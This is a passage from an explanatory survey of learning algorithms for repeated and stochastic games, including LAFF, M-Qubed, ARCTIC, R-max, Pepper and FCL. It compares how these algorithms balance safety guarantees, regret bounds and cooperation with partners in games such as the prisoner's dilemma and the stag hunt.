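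DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's total regret grows no faster than that of Optimistic Q-learning in a fixed environment. Its average regret therefore shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/3}$ over $T$ rounds, so making the game a thousand times longer reduces average regret to about a tenth. They also prove that a bounded-memory player who tries to exploit LAFF can't average more than its fair share in the long run, provided a fair outcome is enforceable.

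The regret bound doesn't cover bounded-memory players against whom even a best response earns LAFF less than its fairness threshold, because LAFF punishes them instead of adapting. It also leaves out followers whose standard of fairness lies between the two in the table, and adversarial players who get almost their fair share or more while LAFF plays its maximin strategy. This last exclusion has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, since nobody can earn more than 0.2 against constant defection. In the version of Chicken discussed earlier, it rules out every adversarial player, because LAFF's maximin strategy is to yield, and a player facing constant yielding always gets at least its fair share of 0.84. LAFF therefore has no safety guarantee in that game, and against a player who never yields, it can end up with less than the 0.33 it could secure.

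DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games of 200,000 rounds each. These are the average payoffs when Bully was the row player:

| Column player | Bully's payoff | Column player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| S++ | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| M-Qubed | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Manipulator | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 |

LAFF earned about 0.12 less per round than S++, but it lowered Bully's payoff by 0.25. Among the eight algorithms tested, the best choice against LAFF was LAFF itself, with a payoff of 0.77. But Bully and Q-learning were also the best choices against each other, so that pairing was stable too. In three of the games, LAFF's regret against a Q-learner and a forgiving form of tit-for-tat kept growing in proportion to time. DiGiovanni and Tewari think LAFF's tests may have been badly tuned for those games or may need longer games. LAFF's fixed idea of fairness can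 also keep it from cooperating with players who have a different but reasonable one.

### Permanent or reversible?

The algorithms differ most in whether they can change their minds:

| Algorithm | What triggers the switch | What it switches to | Can it return? | Is it Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Qubed (2011) | Low estimates, or a total loss at the tolerance | Maximin strategy | Yes after low estimates, no after the loss | Yes, with the Sarsa update |
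| MetaStrategy | Average payoff below the maximin value | Maximin strategy | Yes | No |
| Manipulator | Bargain fails, then average payoff below the maximin value | Best response, then maximin strategy | Not to the bargain | No |
| AWESOME | Others no longer look stationary | One-shot equilibrium | Yes | No |
| CMLeS | No memory length fits the other player | Maximin strategy | Yes | No, but it uses R-Max |
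| Satisficing | Payoff below the aspiration | Another action | Yes | No |
| S++ | Payoffs below the aspiration, or a loss of 100 points | Less ambitious experts, or maximin strategy | Yes, except after the loss | No |
| LAFF | Average payoff below the target or the fair share | Next expert, or enforcing the fair share | No, but the other player can restore cooperation | In part |

For example, a learner might play the prisoner's dilemma with a partner that is still learning and defects for the first 50 rounds, then starts to cooperate. If the learner doesn't cooperate in return within ten rounds, the partner goes back to defecting for good. The learner starts by cooperating and falls back on defection once it has lost 5 points. It loses 0.2 points a round, so it switches after 25 rounds and then earns 0.2 points a round until round 50.

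If the switch is permanent, the learner keeps defecting even after the partner starts cooperating. It earns 1 a round for ten rounds, until the partner stops cooperating, and both get 0.2 a round after that. Over 1,000 rounds the learner averages 0.20. If it instead returns to cooperation once the partner has cooperated three times in a row, both get 0.6 a round from round 54, and the learner averages 0.58. A permanent switch would have done almost as well with a tolerance above 10 points, because the learner would still have been cooperating in round 51. But to set that tolerance, the learner would have had to know roughly how long its partner needed to learn.

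A partner who knows the reversible rule can exploit it. The partner defects for 25 rounds, earning 1 each time. When the learner falls back, the partner cooperates for three rounds, earning 0, and the learner returns to cooperation with a fresh tolerance of 5 points. Repeating this 28-round cycle earns the partner an average of 0.89 a round and the learner 0.11, which is less than the learner's maximin value. The learner isn't secure, because its losses keep growing. A permanent switch would have limited the losses to 5 points.

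Other rules for returning change what the cycle earns. Each row assumes that the partner defects until the learner falls back and then cooperates just long enough to bring it back:

| Learner falls back after | Learner returns after | Learner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new loss of 5 points | 3 cooperative rounds | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| A total loss of 5 points since the start | 3 cooperative rounds | 0.20 | 0.80 |
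| A new loss of 5 points | 17 cooperative rounds | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 betrayals | 3 cooperative rounds | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Keeping one running total for the whole game makes the learner secure, but the partner still does better by cycling than by cooperating. If the learner waits for 17 cooperative rounds before returning, cycling earns the partner slightly less than the 0.6 from steady cooperation, but the honest partner in the example would have given up after ten. It works better to fall back sooner. If the learner falls back after only four betrayals, cycling no longer earns more than cooperating, and the honest partner has to wait only three rounds. A learner can therefore fall back quickly as long as it can also return. But if two learners with this rule both fall back, each waits for the other to cooperate first, so one of them has to try cooperating again without waiting.

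LAFF's strategy for enforcing a fair share largely avoids the problem. A learner that used this strategy from the start would cooperate for two rounds, defect until two rounds after the partner's change, and then cooperate again. It would also average 0.58 over the 1,000 rounds, and no cycle of defection would earn the partner more than 0.6. Even after a permanent switch to this strategy, the learner can still cooperate, because the strategy responds to what the partner does. But it needs the partner's payoffs to work out how long a punishment has to last, and M-Qubed doesn't have them.

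Forgiveness also makes a learner's behaviour easier to predict. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) considers Alice, who chooses among expert strategies, and Bob, who knows how she chooses. If Alice eventually commits to one expert, she may miss a larger payoff from another. But if she never commits, Bob can predict when she is likely to switch and arrange his play so that she learns nothing about an expert's long-term payoff unless she stays with it past that point.

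## How much safety must be given up to reach cooperation?

A perfectly safe player expects a total payoff of at least its maximin value, whatever the others do. This is stricter than security, which allows early losses as long as they disappear from the long-run average. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, studied what players give up by being perfectly safe. Their prisoner's dilemma gives each player 0.75 for mutual cooperation and 0.25 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.

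If a player cooperates with probability $p$ and its partner with probability $q$, the player expects

$$u(p,q)=0.25-0.25\,p+0.75\,q.$$

Cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 0.25 in that round, and its partner's cooperation raises it by 0.75. The maximin value is 0.25, which the player gets by defecting. In the first round, cooperating with any probability $p$ above 0 lowers its expected payoff against a defector below 0.25. A perfectly safe player therefore has to start by defecting and can cooperate only after its partner has done so. If both players are perfectly safe, each waits for the other, and they earn 25 points each over 100 rounds instead of the 75 they would earn by always cooperating.

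Roman and colleagues propose giving up a little safety. A strategy $\sigma_i$ is ε-safe if the player expects to lose at most $\epsilon$ relative to its maximin value $v_i$, even in the worst case:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})]\;\ge\; v_i-\epsilon\quad\text{for every }\sigma_{-i}.$$

In a single round of this game, $\epsilon=0.025$ allows the player to cooperate with probability 0.1. If its partner cooperates too, the player earns more than its maximin value and can risk the surplus in later rounds.

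### Risking only what the player has won

Loss budgets come from work on exploiting weak opponents in zero-sum games. A player who departs from its maximin strategy to exploit a mistake can be exploited by a clever opponent, so it needs a limit on how far it departs. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, credit ε-safety to McCracken and Bowling, whose algorithm adds a small allowance to the budget each round, such as $\beta/t$ in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds, the allowances total roughly $\beta\ln T$. This total grows without limit, but the average per round shrinks to zero, so the algorithm is safe only in an endless game.

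Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found rules that also work in games of fixed length. They had earlier conjectured that no player could exploit an opponent without putting its guaranteed payoff at risk, and these rules proved them wrong. One is to risk only what the player has won in expectation. The player keeps a budget $k$, which starts at 0. In each round it plays the best response to its model of the opponent that is still $k$-safe, and then updates the budget:

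$$k\leftarrow k+u_i(\sigma_i,a_{-i})-v_i.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the player's own mixed strategy and $a_{-i}$ is the action it saw the opponent take. Because a $k$-safe strategy can lose at most $k$ in expectation, the budget never falls below zero. A player that starts with a budget of $k_0$ instead of 0 therefore loses at most $k_0$ in expectation over the whole game.

Luck in the player's own random choices adds nothing to the budget. For example, someone who randomises evenly in rock, paper, scissors has an expected score of 0.5 against any action, so a lucky win doesn't increase the budget. The budget grows only if the opponent makes what Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift, a move that is not a best response to the player's equilibrium strategy. Rock, paper, scissors has no gifts, so a perfectly safe player can never exploit anyone in that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating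 with a defector is a gift worth 0.75. The rule's guarantee also holds in this game because it depends only on the player's own payoffs.

The rule also needs a correct maximin value. In large games such as poker, a player may have only an approximate equilibrium strategy, so Jeary and Turrini use the worst-case payoff of that strategy as the floor instead.

A player can also limit its risk by assuming that its opponent behaves as modelled with probability $p$ and otherwise plays to win. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains that, in zero-sum games, this produces the same behaviour as an $\epsilon$-safe best response to the model for some $\epsilon$. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyses a similar mixture and finds that trusting a belief more raises both the possible gain and the possible loss.

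### A budget that triples

Suppose two players in Roman and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma each start with a budget of 0.025 and cooperate with probability $k/0.25$, or with certainty once the budget reaches 0.25. If both cooperate with probability $p$, each expects to earn $0.5p$ more than its maximin value. Since $p=4k$, this surplus is $2k$, and the expected budget triples:

| Round | Budget | Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
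|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 1 | 0.75 |

Against a constant defector, the player's expected loss in the first round is 0.025. Its budget is then 0, so it defects in every later round. Its total expected loss stays at 0.025 however long the game lasts.

Cutting the starting budget to a thousandth of its size would delay full cooperation only from round 4 to round 10. Roman and colleagues prove more generally that when partners respond to cooperation with more cooperation, the number of rounds before full cooperation grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$ and doesn't increase with the length of the game.

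However, the table assumes that each player can update its budget using its partner's *probability* of cooperating. Roman and colleagues similarly assume that a cooperative partner can see the mixed strategy the player intends to use. Ordinary players see only actions. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's update, a player's budget after round 1 is 0 if its partner defected and 0.75 if its partner cooperated. With probability $0.9^2$, or 81 percent, both players defect in round 1, both budgets fall to 0, and neither player ever cooperates. In the other 19 percent of cases, they cooperate fully by round 3.

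Spreading the budget over more rounds doesn't help, because a player's chances of cooperating before its partner does can total at most 0.1. Even so, each player gains an average of about 9.4 points over 100 rounds for the 0.025 it risks. But to be sure of cooperating with its copy, a player needs a budget of 0.25, enough for one failed attempt. M-Qubed's loss tolerance is a fixed budget too, but it is hundreds of points, because M-Qubed also has to learn what its actions are worth.

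### How ARCTIC performed

Roman and colleagues built these ideas into an algorithm called ARCTIC, short for the title of their paper. ARCTIC plays a best response to a mixture of two beliefs. It puts weight $1-\epsilon$ on facing the worst possible opponent and weight $\epsilon$ on facing a partner that will cooperate more in future if ARCTIC cooperates often enough now. The weight $\epsilon$ normally starts at 0. After each round, it rises or falls with ARCTIC's expected surplus over its maximin value, up to a maximum of 1.

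With the discount factor of 0.9 that Roman and colleagues used in their first simulations, a weight of about 0.04 is enough to make full cooperation the best response early in a long game. But full cooperation loses 0.25 points against a defector, so the weight is not the number of points at risk. Their safety result must therefore be scaled by the range of possible payoffs, which is about 10 for the discounted total of a long game.

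For the main experiments, they trained neural networks on the prisoner's dilemma and on a stag hunt in which both players get 1 if they take the risk together and 0.25 if both play safe. A player who plays safe while the other takes the risk gets 0.75, and the other gets 0. These are average scores over 100 rounds:

| Learner | Prisoner's dilemma, against a copy | Prisoner's dilemma, against an adversary | Stag hunt, against a copy | Stag hunt, against an adversary |
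|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Learner with only the cooperative belief | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, starting at 0 | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, starting at 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

A player could guarantee itself 25 points in either game. Against the adversary, ARCTIC came close to this in every case, while the learner with only the cooperative belief lost most of it. But when two copies of ARCTIC both started with a budget of 0, each earned 72 points less in the stag hunt than plain learners did when paired with each other. Two players without any budget should never start cooperating, so the little cooperation that occurred probably came from randomness in the trained networks. ARCTIC did much better from a budget of 0 when its partner had only the cooperative belief, earning 57.8 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 93.5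 in the stag hunt.

Starting with a budget of 1 made ARCTIC much more cooperative with its copy, and it lost only 0.2 to 0.3 more points against the adversary. Roman and colleagues describe this initial budget as a small amount of risk, but 1 is the whole range of payoffs in a round and would allow four failed attempts to cooperate. The experiments therefore show that ARCTIC can reach cooperation while giving up little safety, but they don't test whether a tiny initial budget is enough.

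ARCTIC also protects only its maximin value. A partner can keep ARCTIC's payoff just above 0.25 and take the rest, which is the kind of exploitation LAFF's fairness test is meant to catch.

### What it costs to learn the payoffs

So far the players have known the game's payoffs. In *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019) asked how much two players lose if they have to learn them. Each joint action gives random payoffs with fixed but unknown averages, and each player sees both payoffs after every round. The players aim for the egalitarian bargaining solution, which LAFF also uses as its standard of fairness.

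The algorithm is optimistic about the payoffs. For each joint action $a$ it keeps the average payoff so far and a margin of error

$$C(a)=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N(a)}},$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of times the players have tried the action and $\delta$ is a small probability of error. It adds the margin to each average, calculates the fair bargain for this optimistic game, and plays it. The bargain never needs more than two joint actions, so the algorithm can find it by checking every pair. If the bargain looks good only because the players have rarely tried one of its actions, playing it soon corrects the estimate.

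A tiny error in one payoff can greatly change the egalitarian solution, so optimism alone isn't enough. If the first player gets 0.5 whatever happens, it has nothing to gain from a bargain, and the egalitarian solution gives the second player its best outcome, 1. But if one joint action gave both players $0.5+\epsilon$, the first player would have something to gain, so the solution would move to that action and the second player would drop from 1 to $0.5+\epsilon$. The algorithm therefore checks for such cases and sometimes departs from the optimistic bargain.

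Tossou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each player's total regret relative to the fair bargain is at most of order $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no algorithm can improve on this order. Detecting a difference of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds of testing. If $\epsilon=T^{-1/3}$, that is about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, and the second player can lose a fixed amount in each. If the test is skipped, the first player can lose $\epsilon$ in every round, which also adds up to $T^{2/3}$.

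Learning to be safe is easier. Against an arbitrary opponent, a version of the algorithm that plays an optimistic estimate of the maximin strategy has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ relative to the maximin value, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. The actual bounds are much looser. In a game with two actions per player, the main term of the bound for the fair bargain allows a loss of about 0.46 per round after a million rounds, and about 0.05 after a billion.

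Tossou and colleagues tell the learner whether it faces a copy of itself or an arbitrary opponent. It aims for the bargain in the first case and for its maximin value in the second. The regret bounds therefore measure the reward lost while learning the payoffs and exclude any lost while testing a stranger. These results don't show that a learner can be safe and also find out whether its partner will cooperate.

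### Partners that defeat any learning rule

Testing a stranger can fail even if the learner knows all the payoffs and the stranger is always willing to cooperate eventually. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* first considers a partner with a permanent fallback. Alice and Bob both get 2 if they match on the right action, but Bob can also play safe, which pays 1. One kind of Bob expects Alice to play the first action, the other expects the second, and both play safe forever after a single wrong move. Alice can't know which Bob she has met, so she can do no better than choose at random and average 1.5.

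The paper's main theorem rules out permanent punishment by assuming that Alice's partner is "open-ended", meaning that the long-run average she earns by committing to any fixed action doesn't depend on what happened before. Alice can therefore recover from any mistake, but there is no limit on how long recovery may take. Some ordinary learners behave this way. For example, a partner using fictitious play responds to all of Alice's past actions, so after 1,000 rounds of one action, she may have to play another for more than 1,000 rounds before he follows.

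In the theorem's game, Alice and Bob each choose one of $N$ actions and get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Bob's strategy depends on how Alice learns:

- **If Alice eventually settles on one action,** Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly done so. From then on, he rewards only one action: he repeats it whenever Alice has just played it, and otherwise keeps playing at random. He chooses the action on which she was least likely to settle. With ten actions, she has at most a 10 percent chance of having settled on it. Otherwise she earns 0.1 a round, though the right action would have earned her 1.
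- **If Alice never stops switching,** Bob plays at random until she is likely to have switched and would match her only afterwards. Every action would earn 1 if she stayed with it, but she almost always leaves too early and earns about 0.1.

An algorithm could also decide at random which kind to be, so the theorem combines the two strategies. Whatever algorithm Alice uses, some open-ended Bob makes her average payoff fall short of the best fixed action's by at least

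$$\frac12\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right]^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as we like. With ten actions this is about 0.32, and with many actions it approaches 0.5.

Bob needs to know Alice's algorithm, and he gives up his own payoff if he shares her interests. For some algorithms that may or may not settle, no program could carry out his strategy. The paper leaves open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. It suggests considering only partners whose reactions are rational given what they believe about Alice, which would exclude many of these Bobs but might still allow natural learners.

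Crandall reached a similar limit with a measure called disappointment, which is how much more a learner would have earned by following its best expert strategy from the start, given how the partner would have reacted. Consider 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma that pays 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. A learner who always defects against tit-for-tat averages 0.24 a round. Its ordinary regret is zero, but its disappointment is 0.36 a round, because steady cooperation would have earned 0.6.

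Crandall shows that no algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment against an unknown partner. An algorithm with that guarantee would be safe if its experts included the maximin strategy, and it would also do well in self-play if they included a good strategy for playing its own copy. His counterexample is a partner that cooperates for 100 rounds, then keeps cooperating only if the learner's first 100 actions matched a secret sequence. Otherwise it defects forever. An expert that plays the sequence and then always defects averages close to 1, while a learner that misses the sequence can expect no more than 0.2 in the long run. There are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences, so no algorithm can guarantee disappointment below one minus the maximin value, which is 0.8 in this game.

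Such a partner is artificial, but learners had trouble with ordinary partners in Crandall's tests. Of four existing algorithms for choosing among experts, only S got its average disappointment below 0.05 within 1,000 rounds against all four fixed strategies. None of the four algorithms kept its disappointment low against the reinforcement learners.

### Guarantees against partners who forget

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, looked for conditions under which such guarantees become possible again. Their measure, repeated policy regret, also takes the others' reactions into account:

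$$R_T=J_T(\pi_1,\pi_{-1})-\min_{\hat\pi_1\in\mathcal C}J_T(\hat\pi_1,\pi_{-1}).$$

$J_T$ is the player's total expected loss over $T$ rounds, and $\mathcal C$ is the set of alternative strategies, which may change over time. The goal is for $R_T$ to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret approaches zero. Two players who use tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma meet this goal, because each could have gained only 0.4 in total, by defecting in the last round. Their ordinary regret, however, is 0.4 in every round.

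Liu and colleagues show that the goal cannot be reached in general unless the alternatives change slowly and neither they nor the partner have perfect memory. If the alternatives could change quickly, one of them could guess every coin toss correctly in hindsight. To show why the partner's memory matters, they use an example in which the player's first move acts as a password. The partner opens with one of two signals. After one signal, it copies the player's first action forever, and after the other, it does the opposite forever. If the partner knows the player's strategy, it can choose the signal that gives lasting defection at least a 50% chance, even though a different first move by the player would have led to lasting cooperation. The partner only has to remember one round, because it can preserve the result by repeating its own last action.

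The 2011 version of M-Qubed can also respond to early losses forever, because its second fallback is permanent. To exclude such partners, Liu and colleagues require that earlier rounds have less influence on a partner's actions. If two histories agree on the last $L$ rounds, the probabilities of an action following each may differ by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. Exact tit-for-tat also breaks this condition, because it always cooperates after cooperation and never after defection, so no finite factor can bound the difference.

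They offer three ways to reduce the regret. The first requires a procedure for solving a difficult optimisation problem, which may take too long in practice. The second simplifies the problem by covering only changes to the player's strategy in one round at a time. But its guarantee requires $\gamma$ to be at most 1/8 in two-player games. Under that limit, one cooperative move can raise the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by at most 1/15. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, the player gains about 0.05 from this but gives up at least 0.2 by cooperating. The partner's later reactions add too little to make up the difference, so the player has no reason to cooperate.

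The second method is more useful in the stag hunt, where taking the risk is immediately worthwhile if the partner is likely to take it too. Liu and colleagues ran the method 10,000 times from random starting strategies, in a version of the game where the risk is worthwhile if the partner takes it more than two thirds of the time. They report that the method led players to the better equilibrium more often.

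The third method allows the partner to react more strongly. The partner may use a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes makes mistakes, as long as it remembers a fixed number of rounds, keeps some minimum probability of taking each action, and changes its strategy slowly. To reduce the average regret to $\epsilon$, the player needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, if the total change in strategies stays the same. Halving the regret takes about 16 times as many rounds. The player also needs to know the partner's probabilities after each possible recent history, not just its actions, and would have to estimate them when playing with a stranger.

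If all players keep this regret low, their strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, within the limits on how quickly each player could change its strategy. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so players can have no regret, even when they account for each other's reactions, and still never cooperate.

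## Does the design carry over to games with many states?

In the repeated games discussed so far, the players face the same payoff table in every round. In a stochastic game, or Markov game, each state has its own table, and the players' actions affect which state comes next.

The maximin value then depends on the future as well as on the current table. Suppose one action guarantees a player 0.4 and leaves the state unchanged, while another guarantees 0.6 but permanently moves the game to a state where the player can guarantee only 0.1. The maximin strategy for the current table takes the 0.6, but the maximin value of the long game is 0.4. A player who doesn't know the game has to learn where each action leads and what they can guarantee there. Minimax-Q learns this slowly, and only for the parts of the game it visits.

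High starting estimates lead M-Qubed to try new actions. In a larger game, optimism must also lead the learner to states it has never reached, and the learner may not be able to undo a wrong move.

### R-max

R-max deals with unfamiliar states by assuming the best about them. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) developed it for two-player stochastic games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The player keeps a model that lists, for every state and joint action, the payoff and the chances of moving to each next state. In the initial model, every joint action pays the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that pays the same reward forever. The player calculates the maximin strategy for this model over the next $T$ rounds, plays it and records the results. Once it has seen a joint action often enough in a state, it replaces that entry with what it observed and calculates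 a new strategy.

The opponent influences which entries the player sees, so the player can't decide by itself when to explore, but R-max doesn't require it to. As long as play stays among familiar entries, the model is accurate and the player earns about what the model predicts, which is at least the true maximin value. If play reaches an unfamiliar entry, the player may earn less, but it learns something about that entry. The number of entries is limited, so an opponent can cause losses this way only a limited number of times.

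With probability at least $1-\delta$, R-max comes within $2\epsilon$ of the best average payoff that a player who knew the game could guarantee. Here $T$ is the number of rounds such a player would need to get within $\epsilon$ of its long-run average. The time R-max takes is polynomial in $T$, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. But polynomial doesn't mean fast. In a game with $N$ states, the proof requires at least

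$$\left(\frac{4NTR_{max}}{\epsilon}\right)^3$$

visits to an entry before the player trusts its observations. With ten states, $T=10$, payoffs up to 1 and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 64 billion visits per entry.

The guarantee is also weaker if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose action a pays 0.5 a round and keeps the player in the same state, while b leads to a state that pays 0.1 forever. Once R-max has learned about a, it still assumes b will lead to the maximum payoff, so it tries b and can never get back. A player who knew the game could have guaranteed itself 0.5 a round. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that no learner can know which action is right without trying the others, so they measure success against the value of the worst starting state, here 0.1. They consider their results interesting mainly for games in which the players can get from any state to any other.

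A learner can avoid losing payoff to such mistakes if it can practise in a simulator first. Martin and Sandholm (2020) studied this case in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games*. The learner controls both players for a limited number of practice games, whose payoffs don't count, and then has to choose a strategy that a fully informed opponent can exploit as little as possible.

The learner should choose the strategy with the best expected worst-case payoff, which can differ from the maximin strategy for the average payoff table. Suppose action *b* always pays 0.4. Action *a* pays 1 against one of the opponent's two moves and 0 against the other, and the learner thinks each move is equally likely to be the one that makes *a* pay 0. In the average table, *a* pays 0.5 against both moves and looks safer than *b*. But an opponent who knows which move makes *a* pay 0 would always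 play it, so *a* guarantees nothing and the learner should choose *b*.

Two methods consistently did best in the practice games. One samples a possible game from the learner's beliefs and plays its equilibrium, and the other uses optimistic estimates of each player's payoffs. Such practice could give a learner a fallback before it plays with others, though it wouldn't show whether an unfamiliar player will cooperate.

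### Pepper

R-max aims only for a guaranteed payoff, so it has no reason to risk cooperation. Crandall (2012), in *Just Add Pepper*, borrowed its optimistic model to extend M-Qubed and other matrix-game learners to stochastic games. His method, Pepper, runs a separate copy of the learner in every state and gives each copy a payoff table that includes future rewards:

$$R(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

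Here $a$ is a joint action, $r$ is the immediate payoff, $P$ gives the probability of moving to each next state, and $V(s')$ is what the player expects to earn from state $s'$ until the episode ends. The player sees the other player's actions but not that player's payoffs, and it has to learn $P$ from experience. It knows the highest reward it could earn in an episode and starts every state at that value.

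The difficulty is how to estimate $V$ while both players are still learning. If it's too low, the player may give up on a route that leads to cooperation. If it stays too high, the player keeps chasing rewards that never come. Pepper therefore blends two estimates. The realistic one, $V^{on}$, averages the entries of the payoff table according to how often each joint action has occurred. The hopeful one, $V^{off}$, depends on the learner. For M-Qubed it is the highest Q-value among recently visited memory states, rescaled from a discounted total to a single payoff. The blend is

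$$V(s)=\lambda\max\{V^{off}(s),V^{on}(s)\}+(1-\lambda)V^{on}(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\,1-\frac{n}{C}\right\},$$

where $n$ counts visits to the state since any entry in its payoff table last fell to a new low, and $C$ is 1,000 in Crandall's experiments. Suppose the hopeful estimate is 7 and the realistic one is 5. After 250 visits without a new low the blend is 6.5, and after 1,000 visits it is 5. A new low sets $\lambda$ back to 1, so the player stays hopeful until the bad news stops.

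Crandall tested Pepper in a prisoner's dilemma on a grid. Two players start in opposite corners, and each earns 10 for leaving through any of four gates and loses 1 per move. If only one player goes through gate 1, that player gets out quickly but gates 1 to 3 close, so the other has to take the long way to gate 4. If both try gate 1, it closes and they have to use gate 3. Cooperating means avoiding gate 1. Over an episode, each player earns 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the other player earns 1.

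The tournament had 12 entrants, including four fixed strategies. Each pair played 200,000 episodes, and Crandall scored the last 10,000. These are some of the average payoffs per episode:

| Learner | Against a copy | Against constant defection | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant cooperation | Tournament average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Qubed with Pepper | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.86 | 7.00 | 3.70 |
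| S with Pepper | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.69 | 7.00 | 3.32 |
| Fictitious play with Pepper | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 3.11 |
| Plain Q-learning | 2.15 | 1.31 | 3.37 | 6.96 | 2.96 |
| Minimax learner | 1.99 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 6.97 | 2.91 |
| Friend learner | 1.93 | -0.94 | 1.99 | 2.98 | 0.29 |

M-Qubed came first, ahead of constant defection (3.51) and tit-for-tat (3.47). It also took over the population in an evolutionary version. In this game, it still cooperated with its copy and earned the maximin value of 2 against a defector.

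Blending the two estimates mattered. With only the realistic estimate, M-Qubed still cooperated with its copy, but WoLF-PHC, a learner that usually defects, exploited it. With only the hopeful estimate, M-Qubed's payoffs fell sharply in both pairings. In one trial, two copies settled on strategies with which neither entered a gate within 200 moves.

But M-Qubed didn't learn to cooperate consistently with tit-for-tat, as it can in the matrix game. Tit-for-tat chooses its gate based on what its partner did in the previous episode. Each copy of M-Qubed stores only the last joint action in its own state, so it can't connect a defection at gate 1 with a punishment that begins elsewhere on the grid. Crandall describes this as a general drawback of learning separately in each state.

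M-Qubed with Pepper also learned much more slowly than the other Pepper algorithms. Its security proof doesn't carry over automatically, because each copy calculates its maximin value from a payoff table that contains estimates, and each has its own loss tolerance. With three moves per player, the published settings give every copy a tolerance of at least 1,350 points, so the total tolerance grows with the number of states. Crandall's results also come from a single game that restarts after every episode, so no mistake is permanent.

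### Learning cooperation and retaliation separately

M-Qubed keeps a single set of estimates in each state and has to revise them when its partner changes. Each player in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) instead learns cooperation and retaliation in separate Q-tables, so it can switch between them without relearning either. With $N$ players, each player keeps $2N+1$ tables. One is for the joint policy with the highest total reward. Two more for each player in the game estimate the most that player could gain by defecting and the best it could do while everyone else tries to keep its payoff low. Q-learning can estimate the value of one policy while the player follows another, so the same experience updates all the tables.

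The method, called FCL, works in symmetric games, where the players' roles are interchangeable. If the best joint policy favours one role, the players rotate roles between episodes so that everyone earns the same on average.

To detect defection, the players have to tell it apart from exploration. They share a random seed that determines when everyone explores. At any other time, a departure from the cooperative policy counts as defection, and the others retaliate for

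$$K=\left\lceil\frac{V^d-V^c}{V^c-V^r}\right\rceil$$

episodes. $V^d$ is the defector's payoff from defecting, $V^c$ its payoff from cooperating and $V^r$ the most it can get during retaliation. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, this gives one round, one fewer than LAFF uses. Jacq and colleagues found that an extra round made FCL much more robust against selfish learners.

FCL is provably a learning equilibrium, which means that after some point, no player can raise its average payoff by switching to another learning algorithm while the rest use FCL. In experiments on matrix and grid games, neither Q-learning nor a policy-gradient learner scored more against FCL than FCL itself did. In a three-player game about dividing a cake, robbing the others initially gave a higher payoff (0.5) than sharing (1/3), but a Q-learner facing two FCL players learned to share.

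The proof assumes that every player sees the others' actions and rewards, and that only one player defects at a time. FCL also isn't secure, because its fallback is to punish. In Chicken, it gets 0 whenever it punishes a player who never yields.

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) trains a cooperative policy and a selfish one before play starts, using self-play in a simulator. During the game, it estimates how much more the partner gained from each action than from the action the cooperative policy would have taken, and adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy until the partner's expected loss exceeds that total, and then it cooperates again.

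In the same prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 0.5, the first defection would bring the total to 0.4 and go unpunished. A second would bring it to 0.8 and trigger punishment. Each round of mutual defection lowers the partner's payoff by 0.4 compared with cooperation, so three rounds are enough to make defecting unprofitable. The threshold is useful in large games, where the estimated gains are noisy and a stricter rule would punish partners who had not defected.

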